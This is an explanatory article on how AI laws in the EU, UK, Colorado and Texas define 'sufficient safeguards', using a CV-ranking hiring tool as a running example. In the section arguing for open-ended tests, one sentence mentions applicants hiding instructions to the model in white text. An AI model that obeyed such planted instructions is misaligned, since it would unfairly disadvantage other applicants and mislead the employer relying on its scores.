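# What counts as sufficient safeguards in AI regulation

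## What does the law mean by sufficient safeguards?

In AI regulation, sufficient safeguards are the measures a company must take before the law treats its AI system, or its use of one, as safe enough. Statutes seldom use that phrase. They require "reasonable care", "appropriate" measures, or a risk "judged to be acceptable", and the company has to work out what that means for a hiring tool or a credit score. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure for preventing, detecting or repairing harm, such as testing a system for bias before release, keeping a log of its outputs, or giving a rejected applicant a way to reach someone who can change the result.

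The developer builds an AI system or model and supplies it to others. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, uses the term "provider" for this party. The term also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name, even if it charges nothing, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. An employer that builds a hiring tool for itself and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

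The regulator is the public authority that enforces the rules. Under the AI Act this is a national market surveillance authority, under UK data protection law it is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and in Colorado it is the attorney general. The affected person is anyone who bears the consequences of the tool's use. That person usually has no contract with the developer, had no say in choosing the tool, and may not know it exists.

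### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer with offices in Dublin, London and Denver buys a tool for ranking job applicants. A vacancy draws 400 applications. The tool extracts skills, education and past jobs from each CV, compares them with the job description and records of earlier hires, and scores each applicant. A recruiter sees the list in order of score, reads the top 20 CVs and invites six people to interview. The recruiter can choose someone from further down the list but seldom does. The employer has never seen the tool's training data, and the developer never learns who got the job. The applicant ranked 140th is rejected. She may have been a weaker candidate, or she may have taken two years out to raise a child and been marked down because the tool learned from old hiring records to score such gaps lower.

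### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The AI Act sets out four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. The next level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet a long set of duties. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, have disclosure duties. Everything else, which is most AI, has no such duties.

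The European Commission's *Article 6* text sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law. Or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and the marking of exams. A system on that list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

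In the European Commission's draft guidelines, the *Employment* page of examples applies this to hiring. Software that only schedules interviews is exempt, and so is software that files CVs in a searchable database. A tool that scores and ranks candidates for a shortlist is high-risk, even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. The employer's tool is plainly of this kind.

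For a high-risk system, the developer must manage risk, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give the deployer usable instructions, design for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before release, the developer must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, the employer, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authority. EU legislators postponed the duties for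 Annex III systems, so none of this binds the employer until 2 December 2027.

### Three ways to say how much is enough

An open-ended test calls for a judgement without listing what satisfies it. Article 26 opens with one: deployers must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use a high-risk system as its instructions direct. An employer must decide for itself whether an hour's training for the recruiter is appropriate, or whether reading 20 CVs out of 400 is, and finds out for certain only if an authority or a court later disagrees. Such wording appeals to legislators because it fits every use and does not go out of date. But it leaves everyone who has to comply uncertain, and legislators sometimes decide that the uncertainty is too great. Colorado's AI law of 2024 imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. The replacement that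 the governor signed on 14 May 2026 drops that duty, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law instead sets specific requirements on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), and these are due to start on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays them.

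The UK's General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) sets a conditional test, of the form "if not X, then Y", in Articles 22A to 22C. Its formal title is still *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The test applies to significant decisions, meaning those that have a legal effect on a person or a similarly serious one. If an organisation makes such a decision without "meaningful human involvement", it must have safeguards that tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If there was meaningful involvement, this duty does not apply. The articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban that had narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift to a more permissive framework built around safeguards.

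In the London office, a person read twenty of the applications. It is hard to see any human involvement in the other 380, so those rejections look like solely automated decisions. Someone still has to decide what counts as "meaningful" involvement, although ministers can settle that by regulation for particular kinds of case. The four safeguards are a minimum, since the article requires measures that "consist of or include" them, and ministers may add more.

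Under the AI Act, by contrast, human involvement does not by itself take a hiring tool out of the high-risk class, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns employers. It matters only as evidence that the tool performs a minor task. A recruiter who reads CVs more carefully could therefore relieve the employer of the Article 22C duties in London without changing the tool's classification in Dublin.

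The remaining approach is to name measures that count as enough. Under Article 26, if a bank or other financial institution is subject to EU financial-services rules on internal governance and complies with them, its duty to monitor its high-risk AI "shall be deemed to be fulfilled". As worded, this covers a bank that uses AI to rank CVs as well as one that uses it to score loans. For developers, the Act has a broader device, the harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard, a developer that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline explains. This presumption is weaker than the Article 26 rule because an authority can rebut it by showing that the system falls short. Under Article 26, the authority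 can dispute little except whether the bank followed the financial rules. A safe harbour is a similar device that protects a company from some or all liability if it has taken stated measures.

### Whether a measure exists, works and leaves an acceptable risk

People who argue over whether safeguards are sufficient often mean different things by "sufficient". One may mean that the company put the safeguards in place, another that the safeguards work, and a third that the public should accept the remaining risk. Establishing one of these does not establish the others.

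All three appear in the European Commission's *Article 9* text, which covers risk management by developers of high-risk systems. The developer must establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system, and an inspector can check much of that from the files. The developer must also test whether the AI system works, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. Finally, the safeguards must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall.

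Suppose the developer of the CV tool decides before release that, among equally qualified applicants, a woman's chance of reaching the top 20 may be no more than five percentage points below a man's. Testing finds a gap of three points, so the developer has taken a measure and the tool has passed. But out of every 1,000 qualified women who apply, about 30 still miss a shortlist that they would have made as men. Further testing cannot show whether that is tolerable. It depends on what the alternative is (human recruiters may do worse), what it would take to close the gap, and how much weight one gives to the harm to those 30 women.

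The difference between taking a measure and having one that works matters in practice. Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers talked to the ICO about how they automate recruitment. The ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (2026) that many employers who automate were likely relying on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires for them. Most of the employers thought their tools were supporting a human decision, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). Because they trusted a human reviewer who was a safeguard only on paper, they did not put in place the safeguards they needed. The employers were volunteers and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings do not give a national rate, though firms that volunteer to discuss their hiring software with the regulator are probably not the most careless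 ones.

Commenters raised similar worries in the United States when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, gathered views on AI accountability. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) includes a response from the Cordell Institute, a research centre on medicine and law, which describes transparency requirements and bias checks as "necessary but not sufficient for true accountability". Researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago went further and called for firm limits on how companies may build and deploy AI systems, in addition to any procedural requirements.

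Acceptability is the hardest of the three to settle, and Article 9 does not specify who judges it. Presumably the developer judges first, since it runs the risk management system, and a market surveillance authority may disagree later. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act sets no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion on privacy, and expects standards bodies and regulators to supply them over time. Teichmann reads the article as a version of a safety engineering rule that requires a company to keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That may be a sensible way to apply Article 9, but the text does not include this test. It requires developers to reduce risk through design as far as "technically feasible", which on its face takes no account of cost.

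*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticized the same gap while the Act was still a draft. It called the Commission's approach to acceptability "unworkable" and argued that the test should include reasonableness and a weighing of costs against benefits. The final text partly answers this objection by replacing "any" residual risk with the "relevant" residual risk, and by covering only risks that developers can "reasonably" reduce through design or information.

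If the law treats a list of measures as sufficient, the developer mainly has to prove that it took them. With a harmonised standard, for example, the standards body has in effect already decided that a system built to the standard leaves an acceptable risk. Under an open-ended test, the developer has to defend its own judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Four kinds of measure

Companies and regulators have four main kinds of measure for giving these answers. A contract between developer and deployer divides the work and liability between them, and only the contract can show what each side promised the other. Continuous risk assessment repeats the search for hazards for as long as the system is in use, so it can show that a risk has grown since release, perhaps because the employer has started using the tool for a kind of job it was not designed for. An audit trail records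 what the system did, on what input, in which version, and who acted on the result, so it can show what happened to a particular applicant, such as the woman in 140th place. Standards with certification can show a buyer or regulator that an outside body has checked the company against the same benchmark as its competitors.

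## Why are vague and conditional tests hard to follow?

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes what counts as compliance before anyone acts, as a speed limit does. A legal standard calls for a judgement, such as whether someone took reasonable care, and a court or regulator makes that judgement afterwards. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, give the example of a spill in a grocery store. The law does not give the store three minutes to clean it up. It requires reasonable care in the circumstances, and circumstances vary. Open-ended tests in AI law, such as the duty of reasonable care that Colorado has since dropped, are legal standards of this kind. (Technical standards, confusingly, mostly work like rules, because they set out in advance what to do.)

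### Who works out the answer, and when

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares legal rules and standards by who has to work out what the law requires. Rules usually take more work to make because legislators have to study the problem first. With a standard, everyone who has to follow it and every court that applies it must work out what it requires. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires of them.

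A rule is therefore worth the work of drafting when many people face the same question. If a thousand employers use tools to rank CVs under a duty to take "appropriate measures", each pays a lawyer to guess at much the same answer. Kaplow also separates when a legal question is answered from how detailed the law is. This distinction is useful for the AI Act, because Article 9 covers risk management in great detail but leaves open what risk is "acceptable".

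A company cannot look up what is reasonable. Patel and colleagues build on a survey by Tobia, who found that people place the reasonable amount of something between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. If so, copying competitors may not be enough, and doing the best imaginable is more than the law requires. Asking a chatbot also has problems. Patel and colleagues asked 500 people and 26 language models 25 questions about reasonable amounts, including how many data breaches a year are reasonable for a technology company. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's, but they were more uniform and tended to favour companies and the government. A compliance officer who relies on a chatbot may therefore be more confident about what is reasonable than is justified.

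### How uncertainty leads to too much care or too little

Suppose the developer of the CV tool can spend £10,000, £20,000 or £30,000 a year on testing and correcting it, and the expected harm to applicants is then £40,000, £15,000 or £12,000. The total cost to society is £50,000, £35,000 or £42,000, so spending £20,000 is best. But the developer pays only for its care and any penalty, not for the harm. Under an open-ended legal test, it can only estimate how likely the regulator is to find its care inadequate, say 90%, 40% or 5% at the three levels of spending.

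| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Chance of a penalty | Developer's expected cost if the penalty is 60 | Developer's expected cost if the penalty is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 90% | 64 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 35 | 40% | 44 | 26 |
| 30 | 12 | 42 | 5% | 33 | 30.75 |

With a penalty of 60, the developer does best by spending 30. The last 10 of spending prevents only 3 of harm, but it cuts the expected penalty from 24 to 3. With a penalty of 15, the developer does best by spending 10, because spending another 10 would cut the expected penalty by only 7.5. The wording of the law and the developer's reading of it are the same in both cases.

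Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, explain why the result can go either way. Uncertainty gives a careless firm some chance of escaping liability, which weakens its reason to take care. But each extra bit of care also lowers the chance of liability, and that can push a firm past the best level. They write the balance, for a firm that must pay for all the harm if a court holds it liable, as

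[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

Here x is the amount of risk the firm runs, x\* is the best amount for society, L is the expected harm, F is the chance of liability, and the prime marks a rate of change. The expression gives the firm's net gain from running slightly more risk than x\*. If it is positive, the firm takes too little care, and if it is negative, the firm takes too much. Courts' errors do not cancel out, even if courts are too strict as often as they are too lenient. Calfee and Craswell find that, with such errors, firms are most likely to take too little care when the best level of risk is close to zero.

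A regulator could in principle correct this by choosing the right penalty. In the example, any fixed fine between 20 and about 28.6 leads the developer to spend 20. The traditional advice is to divide the harm by the chance of punishment, which gives a fine of 15 ÷ 0.4 = 37.5, but at that level the developer spends 30. Calfee and Craswell show that this advice fails for fixed fines because the firm responds to how much each step of care changes its chance of punishment. To find the right fine, the regulator would need to know the developer's private estimates of those chances, which are hard to learn.

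A clear requirement removes most of the difficulty. Suppose a rule requires the developer to spend 20 and the regulator catches every breach. Spending only 10 would cost the developer 70 in total with the heavy penalty and 25 with the light one, so it spends 20 in both cases. Enforcement still matters, because with the light penalty the developer goes back to spending 10 if it thinks the regulator will catch it less than two times in three.

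The line also has to be in the right place. If the regulator wrongly sets it at 10, the developer complies by spending 10 whatever the penalty, so raising the fine doesn't reduce the total cost to society, which is 50. That is more than the 42 under the vague test with the heavy penalty. And because every developer complies, the regulator gets little sign that the line is wrong.

Calfee and Craswell's model assumes that firms maximise profit and know the odds they face. Real developers are probably more risk-averse, especially small ones that a single fine could ruin, and the model suggests that risk-averse firms lean further towards taking too much care. How regulators choose their cases also matters. Baker and Raskolnikov conclude in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their own paper, that more uncertainty harms firms when regulators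 are more likely to pursue larger violations. A regulator with limited staff would probably behave this way.

### "Appropriate" and "acceptable" in the AI Act

A developer reading the AI Act would struggle to come up with even rough percentages like those in the example. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article sets no metrics or thresholds for these requirements. Benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking, by the article's own account.

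Accuracy alone can mean different things. Suppose that 60 of the 400 applicants could do the job well, and that all 20 at the top of the CV tool's list are among them. Every CV the recruiter reads is then a good one, so the tool's precision is 100%. But the shortlist holds only a third of the good applicants, so its recall is 33%. That may suit the employer, but it leaves out 40 good applicants. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the choice of metric should depend on the system's purpose and on which errors do most damage. A filter that selects videos for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some harmless videos, so precision matters most. A shop trying to spot shoplifters may accept false alarms in exchange for higher recall. Article 15 does not specify which measure a hiring tool should favour.

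Robustness is harder still. Broadly, it means that a system keeps performing well when its inputs change. Tamponi and colleagues ask which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes the system has to withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two systems that use the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and researchers tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack on the images, each at three strengths. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams could say that they had tested for robustness, but neither team would have learned much about the other's system from its own test.

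A CV tool might have to cope with odd layouts, foreign qualifications, applicants who stuff their CVs with keywords, or a job market that has changed since its training. A developer could test only for odd layouts and honestly describe the tool as robust. Under Article 9, the developer must also judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, and it will record a small risk because it has not looked for the other problems. Two developers with identical tools could reach opposite conclusions, and neither would obviously have broken the law.

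Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would set shared terms and principles, and domain standards would list the changes a system is likely to meet, with their causes and ways to reduce their effects. The European standards bodies would also keep a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, and developers could propose additions as the technology changes. The proposal responds to a contradiction in the aims of the Commission's own research centre, which wanted a few general requirements that would also be prescriptive enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues call this "a hardly feasible ambition". The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies is more realistic, since it allows specifications by sector and requires at least a range of technical options with guidance on applying them.

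Nobody has tried the full scheme, and someone would still have to make the hardest decision, which is how much accuracy a hiring tool may lose when it processes a foreign CV. But if a committee decided this once for all recruitment tools, each developer would not have to repeat the work, which is the saving Kaplow attributes to rules. The developers' own additions to the repository would be only informative, so following one would presumably give no legal protection until a standards body adopted it.

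### The UK test for automated decisions

The UK's conditional test is hard to follow, though it looks easier than an open-ended one, because it depends on a term that the law introducing it does not define. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which put the test into Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, leaves "meaningful human involvement" undefined. It only requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reach the decision by profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. CV scoring is a clear example. Whether human involvement is meaningful matters more if the tool also uses sensitive data, such as health information, because Article 22B then prohibits a significant decision without meaningful human involvement unless the applicant has explicitly consented or a narrow legal exception applies.

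The regulator, the ICO, has tried to fill the gap with draft guidance on automated decision-making. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives recruitment without meaningful human involvement as an example of a decision that the articles cover. To be meaningfully involved, a person should review the decision while it can still be changed, and have the authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record what the person did. By this measure, the 380 rejections in London that nobody read are solely automated.

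That guidance is much more helpful than the statute, but it is not final. The ICO opened its consultation in March 2026, and its 13 November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still describes the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

Even with good guidance, a conditional test gives employers an incentive to make human review a formality. An employer can lawfully accept that its decisions are automated and provide the four safeguards, or it can involve a person who really decides. Reading 400 CVs at five minutes each takes about 33 hours. Clicking "agree" on 400 scores at 15 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes. The records look alike, because in both cases a named recruiter approved every rejection. An employer that gets away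 with the clicking avoids both a proper review and the safeguards. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* warns employers that human involvement has to be "active and genuine", and that they risk fines if they lack adequate safeguards. To act on that, a regulator has to find out what the recruiter was doing in the 15 seconds spent on each score.

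Nominal review can happen in good faith. Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO about recruitment believed that their tools only supported a human decision. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also reports uncertainty about what the rules cover and inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement.

A more precise condition is easier to apply, but it can still draw the line in the wrong place. Section 80 contains an example. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Anyone can apply that test, but an override button that nobody ever presses seems to count as such an opportunity.

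The other weakness is that the safeguards depend entirely on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the new regime as "a right of challenge with safeguards". An applicant loses that right if somebody was meaningfully involved in rejecting her, however much that person relied on the score. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, identifies this gap in decisions by public authorities and proposes filling it with an older, open-ended duty. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a minister had ordered a council to carry out a school reorganisation without properly finding out whether the council's alternative could work. The House of Lords' decision established that officials must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide.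 Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should therefore inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. This duty would cover cases that Article 22C does not, but only in the public sector, and courts intervene only when no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

The conditional test also gives little guidance on how much is enough when it applies. Article 22C does not specify how full the explanation to the applicant must be, how soon someone must respond to her, or how thoroughly they must review her case. All four safeguards apply to individual decisions, and none requires the tool to be accurate. The woman in 140th place might get her rejection overturned while the tool continues to mark down every other applicant with a career gap, unless some other law stops it. Capability thresholds for the most capable AI models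 work the other way round, as "if X, then Y", so a developer needs the safeguards once its model can do certain dangerous things.

### The case for leaving the test open

One good reason open-ended tests survive in most areas of law is that they adapt. A rule on CV tools written before language models existed is unlikely to have covered applicants who hide instructions to the model in white text, but a duty to take appropriate measures covers them without amendment. Tamponi and colleagues complain about vagueness, but they also warn that fixed standards go out of date and that benchmarks can do so within months.

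Open-ended tests are also harder to game. If the law allowed a gap of five percentage points between men's and women's chances of reaching the top 20, a developer could adjust the order around 20th place until the tool passed, without fixing the bias in the rest of the ranking. Under an open-ended test, doing so might itself count as a failure of care. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, cite work by Ederer and colleagues on pay schemes, where uncertainty about how much each performance measure counts can similarly reduce gaming.

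Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue that vagueness can fit the level of care to each firm. When the required level is clear, firms with very different costs all take exactly that much care, because doing more earns them nothing and doing less makes them liable. When it is uncertain, extra care gradually lowers the risk of liability, so firms that can take care cheaply take more of it. Firms also tend to guess what is reasonable from their own situation, so one with low costs will expect a stricter test. In the paper's model, this can lower the combined cost of accidents and precautions. But a job applicant screened by a small developer's tool may get less protection because the developer's costs are high, even though a rejection harms her just as much.

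Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that legislators cannot remove all uncertainty about AI in advance, and that regulators need some of it in order to learn. The "bathtub" is a sociological model of how pressure from the top of a system changes what individuals do, and how their actions change the system in turn. In the model's application to the AI Act, the Commission sets abstract requirements, and developers have to turn them into tests and design choices. Regulators and standards bodies collect what the developers learn, and the Commission can then improve the rules. Fixing the details too early would cut this process short and might draw the line in the wrong place.

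In their view, the best setting for such learning is a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises a developer's work on its system. In their example, a small company proposes ways to test its recruitment tool and the authority responds. Over several rounds, the two settle on what counts as sufficient robustness or human oversight in that case, and then write an exit report that other authorities and companies can use. A workshop on human oversight run by Ooms and colleagues offers some support for this, as participants found the vague requirements a problem but valued the room to bring in different points of view.

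Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept legal certainty as the long-term aim, so they disagree with critics of vagueness largely about timing. Their argument also depends on the lessons reaching someone who can change the rules. When a company assesses its own recruitment tool, as the Act allows, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues expect what it learns to stay mostly inside the company. Unless many developers enter sandboxes or share their results in some other way, regulators will learn very little from most of the uncertainty, while developers still bear the expense and applicants still suffer from the tools' errors.

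## How can following a framework protect a company in law?

Legislators can keep an open-ended test and still tell companies what will help them meet it. Several US states have tried this by giving a legal benefit to companies that follow a risk management framework, which is a published set of steps for finding and reducing the risks of AI. Their laws and bills mostly name two frameworks: the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. How much a company gains by following one depends on the kind of legal benefit the statute provides.

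### From evidence to immunity

Suppose someone sues the developer of the CV tool in the United States for failing to take reasonable care, and the developer has followed the NIST framework.

If no statute covers the point, following a framework is only evidence that the developer was careful, and a jury can give it as little weight as it likes. The developer doesn't have to prove it was careful, because the other side has to prove it was careless. But one email showing that the developer knew its hiring tool marked down applicants with career gaps and released it anyway would probably count for more than the framework.

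An affirmative defence lets a developer win even if the other side proves a violation, but the developer has to prove everything the statute lists. If the statute requires it to have found the problem, fixed it and followed a framework, a developer that can't prove it fixed the problem loses the defence, even if its records are good.

With a rebuttable presumption, the developer proves something simpler, such as that it completed the documents the statute requires, and the court then presumes that it took reasonable care. The other side can rebut this with evidence of carelessness. The EU's presumption of conformity is an example. In some courts the presumption ends once the other side produces enough evidence for a jury to find carelessness, while in others it must also persuade the jury. A plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case has to do both anyway, so a presumption of reasonable care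 may change less than it seems to. It counts as a stronger device than an affirmative defence because it is easier to obtain, although a defence ends the case once the company has proved it and a presumption does not.

Full immunity bars a claim, however careless the company was, as long as the company shows that it meets the conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) comes close to this. The bill would free developers of the most capable AI models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Proving ordinary carelessness would therefore not be enough for a victim to win damages. OpenAI supports the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, but the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee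 on 22 May 2026.

### What following the NIST framework involves

NIST published the first version of its voluntary framework in 2023. It groups the work into four functions called "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". A company governs by setting policies and making particular people responsible for AI risk. It maps by working out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It measures by testing for those problems, and manages by deciding which to deal with first, acting on them and continuing to monitor. The developer of the CV tool would record that the tool affects rejected applicants as well as recruiters, test whether it ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and decide what to do about the result. A separate profile from 2024 adds suggested actions for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

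The framework sets no minimum score and leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk. The developer could find its gap of three percentage points between men and women, judge it tolerable, write down why, and have followed every step. A competitor could cancel its release over the same gap and also have followed every step. NIST does not certify anyone, so if a statute protects companies that "comply", a court has to decide whether minimal testing still counts as measuring, and how many of the framework's 72 detailed outcomes a small developer may skip. The company's expert and the attorney general's expert will probably disagree. The best proof of compliance is likely to be a dated file that links each part of the framework to something the company did, including occasions when the company changed the product because of a test result. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can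 at least get a certificate from an outside body.

### Texas protects companies that find their own violations

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since January 2026. Lawyers often describe it as providing a safe harbour for following the NIST framework. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* refers to a safe harbour for "substantial compliance". Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a post for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes an affirmative defence for companies that comply.

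The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as passed, is narrower. A court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant "discovers a violation" through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. The framework matters only for the internal review, which counts if the defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The clause therefore protects a company that finds the violation by testing, even if it follows no framework, but not a company that follows the framework and first hears of the violation from the attorney general. The clause does not specify who has to prove the discovery, though that would normally fall to the defendant, and it does not require the company to fix what it found.

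Other parts of the act make following a framework even less important. The attorney general must give every company 60 days' notice, whether or not it follows a framework, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time, documents the cure and changes its policies. The discovery clause therefore seems to matter most for violations that cannot be cured, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for curable ones.

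Few developers of hiring tools are likely to need a defence. The act prohibits developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a difference in outcomes between groups does not prove intent by itself. The CV tool's lower scores for career gaps would probably not break this rule. The act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not they followed a framework, but this presumption has little effect because the prohibitions depend mostly on intent and none of them mentions reasonable care.

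### Colorado's defence and its repeal

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) went much further. Its duty of reasonable care covered known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment, so it would clearly have applied to the CV tool.

The act protected companies in two ways, which later accounts tend to merge. First, it gave a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care to a company that met its requirements and any rules from the attorney general. The requirements for a deployer included a risk management programme, yearly impact assessments, notices to applicants and a route of appeal. A framework mattered only indirectly, because the programme had to be "reasonable considering" the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, along with the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

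The second protection was an affirmative defence. To use it, a company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 (as worded, the text required both), with an equivalent framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated. The company bore the burden of proving this. Both protections applied only when the attorney general brought the case, so a company could not have used either against a rejected applicant who sued under another law.

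No court ever applied them, because the act never took effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that legislators in a special session in August 2025 could not agree on amendments and only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The governor then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. In April 2026 xAI sued, arguing among other things that the act was unconstitutionally vague, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The act's references to two frameworks evidently did not convince everyone that its duty of care was clear.

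The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no safe harbour for following NIST or ISO/IEC 42001. It also removes the duty of reasonable care, so a presumption of reasonable care would no longer apply to anything. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) says companies have lost a presumption tied to the two frameworks. This confuses the old law's protections, but it is right that the protection has gone. Companies instead get 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. The attorney general can refuse this to a company that violated the act knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision expires on 1 January 2030.

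Some companies can still rely on other rules. An insurer subject to Colorado's existing law on insurers' algorithms counts as compliant in its insurance business, but this doesn't extend to its hiring. Lenders and schools can use the notices and procedures they already have under federal law, within limits.

The employer's Denver office therefore has a list to follow. It must tell applicants about the tool, send rejected ones an explanation within 30 days, help them correct wrong data, and keep records for three years. It must also offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", the one remaining open-ended phrase. But doing everything on the list "is not a defense" under any other law. The woman in 140th place can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's older statutes, and the court would divide the fault between employer and developer. In that case, the NIST framework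 would serve only as evidence.

Even the list is not settled. The attorney general filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and took comments until at least 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The act allows those rules to include presumptions about when a tool "materially influences" a decision, which could help employers tell whether the act covers them. The attorney general has also agreed not to enforce either version of the act until a court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override the new act too.

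### Bills in other states

Washington's bill gave frameworks more weight than either law. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026), if a deployer's risk programme aligned with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, a court would presume that the deployer met the bill's related requirements. If the deployer met all the bill's requirements, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care. The bill stalled in the House on 19 February 2026, and LegiScan's *WA HB2157* (2026) lists it as dead. The idea may return, since the state's AI task force used the same two documents as its baseline in a final report on 1 July, according to the PIA Western Alliance, an insurance agents' group.

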